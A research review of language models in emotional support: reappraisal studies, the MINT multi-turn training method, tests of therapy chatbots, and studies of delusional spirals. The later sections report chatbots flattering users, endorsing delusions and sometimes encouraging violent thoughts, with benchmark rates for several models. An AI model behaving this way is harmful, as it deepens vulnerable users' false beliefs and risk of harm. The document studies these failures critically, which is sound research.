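On average, the expert constitutions raised the constitution score by 11.3% over the plain prompt. SPRI with the seed raised it by 6.1% and empathy by 8.4%. Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI as on par with the experts' principles. That seems generous for the constitution score, where SPRI achieved about half the gain, but SPRI did better on empathy for three of the four models. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral scored lower on empathy with the expert constitutions than with no guidance.

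The seed was one of the six RESORT constitutions, so the main version of SPRI still relied on a psychologist's text. Without the seed, the gain in the constitution score almost disappeared for every model except Llama 3 8B. The team sees the modest drop as a sign that SPRI is robust, although the original gain was also modest.

Most of the empathy gain remained without the seed. This fits the earlier worry about the marking scheme. Seeing one of the constitutions gives a model information about what the constitution score rewards, but the empathy score doesn't depend on having seen one. If GPT-4's empathy ratings are accurate, a model can make its replies more empathetic by first writing its own principles, without an expert's help.

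That condition matters because of how GPT-4 rated empathy in 2024. These scores also aren't comparable with the psychologists'. GPT-4o mini scored 7.90 with the plain prompt, about twice the 3.88 that psychologists gave GPT-4 Turbo, but most of the difference comes from the judge, since GPT-4 had already given GPT-4 Turbo 7.52. So the retest doesn't show whether newer models still need psychologists' principles to get good ratings from psychologists.

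Models trained to reason at length before answering may not write better reframes by default. *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Qi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that reframes by o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 resembled human-written ones less than those by the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did. The study measured only similarity to the human versions and involved no clinicians, so a good reframe could have scored low because it differed from them.

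## Reappraisal by language models in emotional support, 2025 and 2026

Neither the 2024 test nor the SPRI retest involved the people who wrote the posts, so the scores can't show whether a reply would have made anyone feel better.

### The 2024 team's conditions

Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't mean language models to replace therapists or ordinary human contact. They saw more promise in models that support people who are helping each other, and cited a study by Sharma and colleagues in which peer supporters wrote more empathic messages when a model suggested edits. Because no model at the time could guarantee harmless replies, they wanted any future application to include a person to filter out harmful ones.

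They also removed offensive and harmful posts by hand and chose a non-clinical, mostly Western setting. They left open whether the method would work in more serious cases, over many turns, or over a long time.

Language models are worth trying for emotional support because professional care is too expensive or too far away for many people. Friends are easier to reach, but empathy takes effort and can wear them out, while a model doesn't get tired. A small model run locally also offers privacy, but that's hard to combine with having a person check the replies, since the checker will usually need to read the messages too.

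### Reappraisals for people with real problems

In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with trained humans in four studies with 3,740 participants in total. In one study, GPT-4 and the humans reappraised made-up stories, and independent raters judged the results. In another, participants described a bad situation from their own lives to a human or to GPT-4, received a reappraisal in real time and rated it. GPT-4 did better in both studies.

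Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the gap between people and GPT. Participants who were paid to produce better reappraisals spent longer on the task but still didn't match GPT. An earlier version of the paper stated this finding in its title, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*.

The real-time study improves on the 2024 test because the person with the problem judges the reply. But the outcome is still that person's opinion of the reply. *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary of the project, lists ratings of effectiveness, specificity, novelty and empathy. Neither the summary nor the abstracts report how people felt before and after, or any follow-up, so it is unclear from them whether the reappraisals people rated as effective reduced their distress.

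Participants also rated reappraisals as less effective when the researchers labelled them as AI-written, though GPT-4's ratings were still higher than the humans'. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, call this drop the AI label effect. An honest service would have to tell people they are talking to a machine, so the labelled result is more relevant.

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five more studies of everyday support. Models did as well as people and sometimes better, depending on the emotional context. Specific, actionable guidance improved support from both models and people, which is consistent with the psychologists' 2024 complaints about vague advice.

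Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) measured participants' feelings in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*. They asked 100 employees of a large US technology company to discuss a stressful work situation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. The chatbot was designed to ask 11 questions. The first seven covered the situation and the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The last four asked for a reappraisal, for example by asking how seeing the trigger as a challenge instead of a threat could change the person's response.

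The chatbot could acknowledge answers and ask for details, but it didn't offer advice or reappraisals, so participants had to come up with their own. One participant, who was nervous about presenting to customers in a non-native language, ended the session with a plan to use automatic captions and pause for questions.

Sessions took about 23 minutes on average. Participants' average rating of their stress about the situation fell from 3.38 just before the session to 3.09 just after, on a five-point scale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that participants came to see stress itself as slightly more useful. Participants' sense that they could cope rose from 2.97 to 3.14, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is a minor problem for the theory, because this is one of the appraisals that the exercise should change.

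The study had no control group, so part of the drop may come simply from writing about a problem for 20 minutes. One participant compared the session to journaling. The study also had no follow-up and no data on people who quit partway. People's messages scored lower for stress on three automated measures towards the end of the conversation, but this is weak evidence because the last questions prompt people to look for opportunities.

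The result says little about RESORT's replies, because the chatbot wrote no reappraisals. The exercise has more in common with the COVID-19 training.

### Longer conversations

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, took up one of the questions from 2024, namely what happens over many turns. The team, which again included Ong and Li, already knew that models tend to follow a template within a single reply. It now trained a classifier to label ten supportive moves, such as validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. For each move it calculated what it calls stickiness, the probability that a supporter who has just used the move will use it again in the next turn:

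`stickiness = P(move in turn t | move in turn t-1)`

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, all now old models, scored between 0.50 and 0.56 in conversations with real users, while human supporters averaged 0.27. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns. They asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, compared with 42% for the human supporters.

A long reply contains more moves and will repeat some by chance, but the models were also far more likely to use a move if they had just used it than if they hadn't, while for humans this made little difference. Users were somewhat less willing to return to a supporter that repeated itself more (a correlation of −0.29). RESORT might well make the repetition worse in a conversation if the same six constitutions went into the prompt at every turn.

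The team's remedy is MINT, short for Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training. During training, the model writes eight candidate replies to the same conversation, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in future. One part of the score is an estimate of quality from a second model, which learned from preferences between counselling replies. The other part rewards a change of approach:

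`novelty = Σ q_k × log(q_k / p_k)`

Here q_k is the share of move k in the new reply, p_k is its share in the supporter's previous reply, and the sum runs over the ten moves. Novelty is zero if the mix of moves stays the same, and it grows when the new reply relies on moves that were rare in the previous one. The team adds a small constant to every count so the formula never divides by zero, and caps novelty at 5.

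The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two small models in the experiment. The empathy score runs from 1 to 5.

| | Words per reply | Empathy | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 20.6 | 2.90 | 0.27 |
| Prompt asking for empathy | 75.0 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing the moves and those already used | 73.2 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Training for quality only | 205.0 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
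| MINT | 169.6 | 4.67 | 0.42 |

MINT raised empathy by 25.3% compared with the simple prompt, averaged over the two models. It cut stickiness by 26.3% on the 4B model but left it unchanged, at 0.51, on the 1.7B model.

Training for quality alone produces nearly all of the empathy gain, but MINT also keeps the model from becoming more repetitive. A prompt reminding the model which moves it had already used reduced repetition slightly more than MINT did, without any training. The results therefore don't quite support Zhan and colleagues' claim that MINT beats every baseline on both measures. Still, the prompt barely improved the 4B model's empathy score, so MINT is better overall.

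One variant rewarded the model for using many different moves within one reply. Under this variant, the 4B model's empathy score fell to 3.49, and its replies became much more self-centred. Iterative guided refinement may carry a similar risk, since it also puts a lot into one reply.

The empathy scores come from a language model. Its ratings agreed with experts' ratings about as well as the experts agree with each other, but the human replies it rated so low were also very short. Nobody in this research has yet talked to a model trained with MINT. Each test conversation contained the original human supporter's earlier replies, so the model never had to continue from its own. The team wants better safeguards before it asks distressed people to try the system live.

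### Ong and colleagues on AI therapists

Ong is also one of seven researchers who argued against using language models as therapists. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, looked at chatbots that treat people without supervision in settings where someone might be in crisis. They used ten clinical guidelines and manuals to list what good therapy requires, then tested models on part of that list.

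The first test measured stigma by giving models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, then asking questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. Neither gave stigmatising answers about people with everyday troubles. This is the weaker of the two tests because, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, a model's survey answers may not predict how it would treat a patient.

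The second test used ten messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one, the writer claims to be dead and is puzzled that everyone is acting normally. All the models asked to hear more, but none told the writer that they were alive. Overall, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate on delusions was about 45%. Sixteen human therapists scored 93%. Five commercial therapy bots responded appropriately about half the time, though each was tested on only ten messages.

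The general models did this badly even with a prompt that summarised the clinical guidelines, including the instruction not to go along with delusions, although the prompt greatly improved their answers. RESORT also relies on written principles, which can apparently make a model much better without making it safe for someone in crisis.

Moore and colleagues also argue that therapy depends on a relationship with someone who has an identity and a stake in the outcome, and that a language model has neither. Better models wouldn't resolve this objection, but it is harder to test, and it may not matter to a patient whose symptoms improve.

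Moore and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Heinz and colleagues in which a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of some common conditions more than being on a waiting list did. They doubt that the result is robust, because the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. But the 2024 team had asked for this kind of human review, so the trial can also count as evidence for supervised use.

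Only 48% of people in the US who need mental health care receive it, and Moore and colleagues take this seriously. They would rather use models to play patients for trainee therapists, or to help people find a therapist and deal with their insurance. Their argument explicitly excludes empathic conversation outside the clinic. So Ong hasn't reversed the 2024 position, which never supported replacing therapists.

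### When the user believes something false

Both clinical and non-clinical users talk to ordinary chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), with Ong as last author, examines what can happen when a vulnerable person uses one for a long time. In a delusional spiral, the user's false beliefs and the chatbot's responses reinforce each other. The study uses 391,562 messages collected from 19 users who reported psychological harm.

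Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages and checked its labels against a sample of 560 that they had labelled themselves. They found sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (more than 80% in the preprint). When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases. They discouraged violent thoughts in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged them in 33.3%.

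These users came forward because something had gone wrong, so the figures don't show how common such spirals are. The logs also can't show how much of the delusion the chatbot caused.

The most common sycophantic behaviour was to summarise what the user had just said, typically by rephrasing it approvingly and then telling the user how special they were or how important the idea was. The approving rephrasing looks a lot like the template of paraphrase and validation that raters find so empathic in single replies. This habit could comfort someone after a breakup, but it could also seriously harm someone who thinks they have discovered a new physics.

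Most of the messages came from GPT-4o, so newer models might behave better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), also with Ong as last author, tested this by replaying parts of 18 users' conversations. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model then checks that reply for 16 behaviours. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behaviour.

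| | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic interest | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, because the researchers picked these passages for their bad original replies, and almost any new reply would look better. GPT-5.4 still did far better than GPT-4o. Progress was uneven among other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher rate of relational behaviour than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). OpenAI and Google helped fund the study.

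Most of these tests used at most 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Real chatbots may also remember earlier conversations, which the test leaves out. But a new model might never have let the conversation get to that point. Moore and colleagues warn that even a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe.

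The study of spirals recommends that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment to users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. It also suggests exploring whether human crisis responders could join a flagged conversation directly, because many users in the study had repeated crises and a hotline number may not be enough.

### Reappraisal and disagreement

None of this contradicts the 2024 ratings, which were for one reply to one post that a researcher had already screened. The ratings did not cover the different tasks of treating a patient or resisting a false belief for weeks.

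Still, sycophancy probably matters for reappraisal too. Moore and colleagues argue that pushing back is an essential part of therapy and that sycophancy works directly against it. Their argument seems to apply to reappraisal, which often has to contradict the person. Sometimes the contradiction is welcome. Andy would probably like to hear that the breakup wasn't all his fault, and a flattering model could easily say so. But RESORT's self-responsibility constitution also covers people who have hurt someone and feel no responsibility, and a flattering model would probably not challenge them.

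Even in the stress study, where the chatbot's questions were meant to challenge people's thinking, one participant complained of "lots of validation" and wanted more challenge.

The 2024 test wasn't designed to detect this. Psychologists judged whether each reply was consistent with the facts in the post, so a reply that accepted a writer's false belief could have passed that check, though they could still have marked it as harmful. The test also covered only single replies, so it can't show whether a model that disagrees kindly at first will still disagree 300 messages later.
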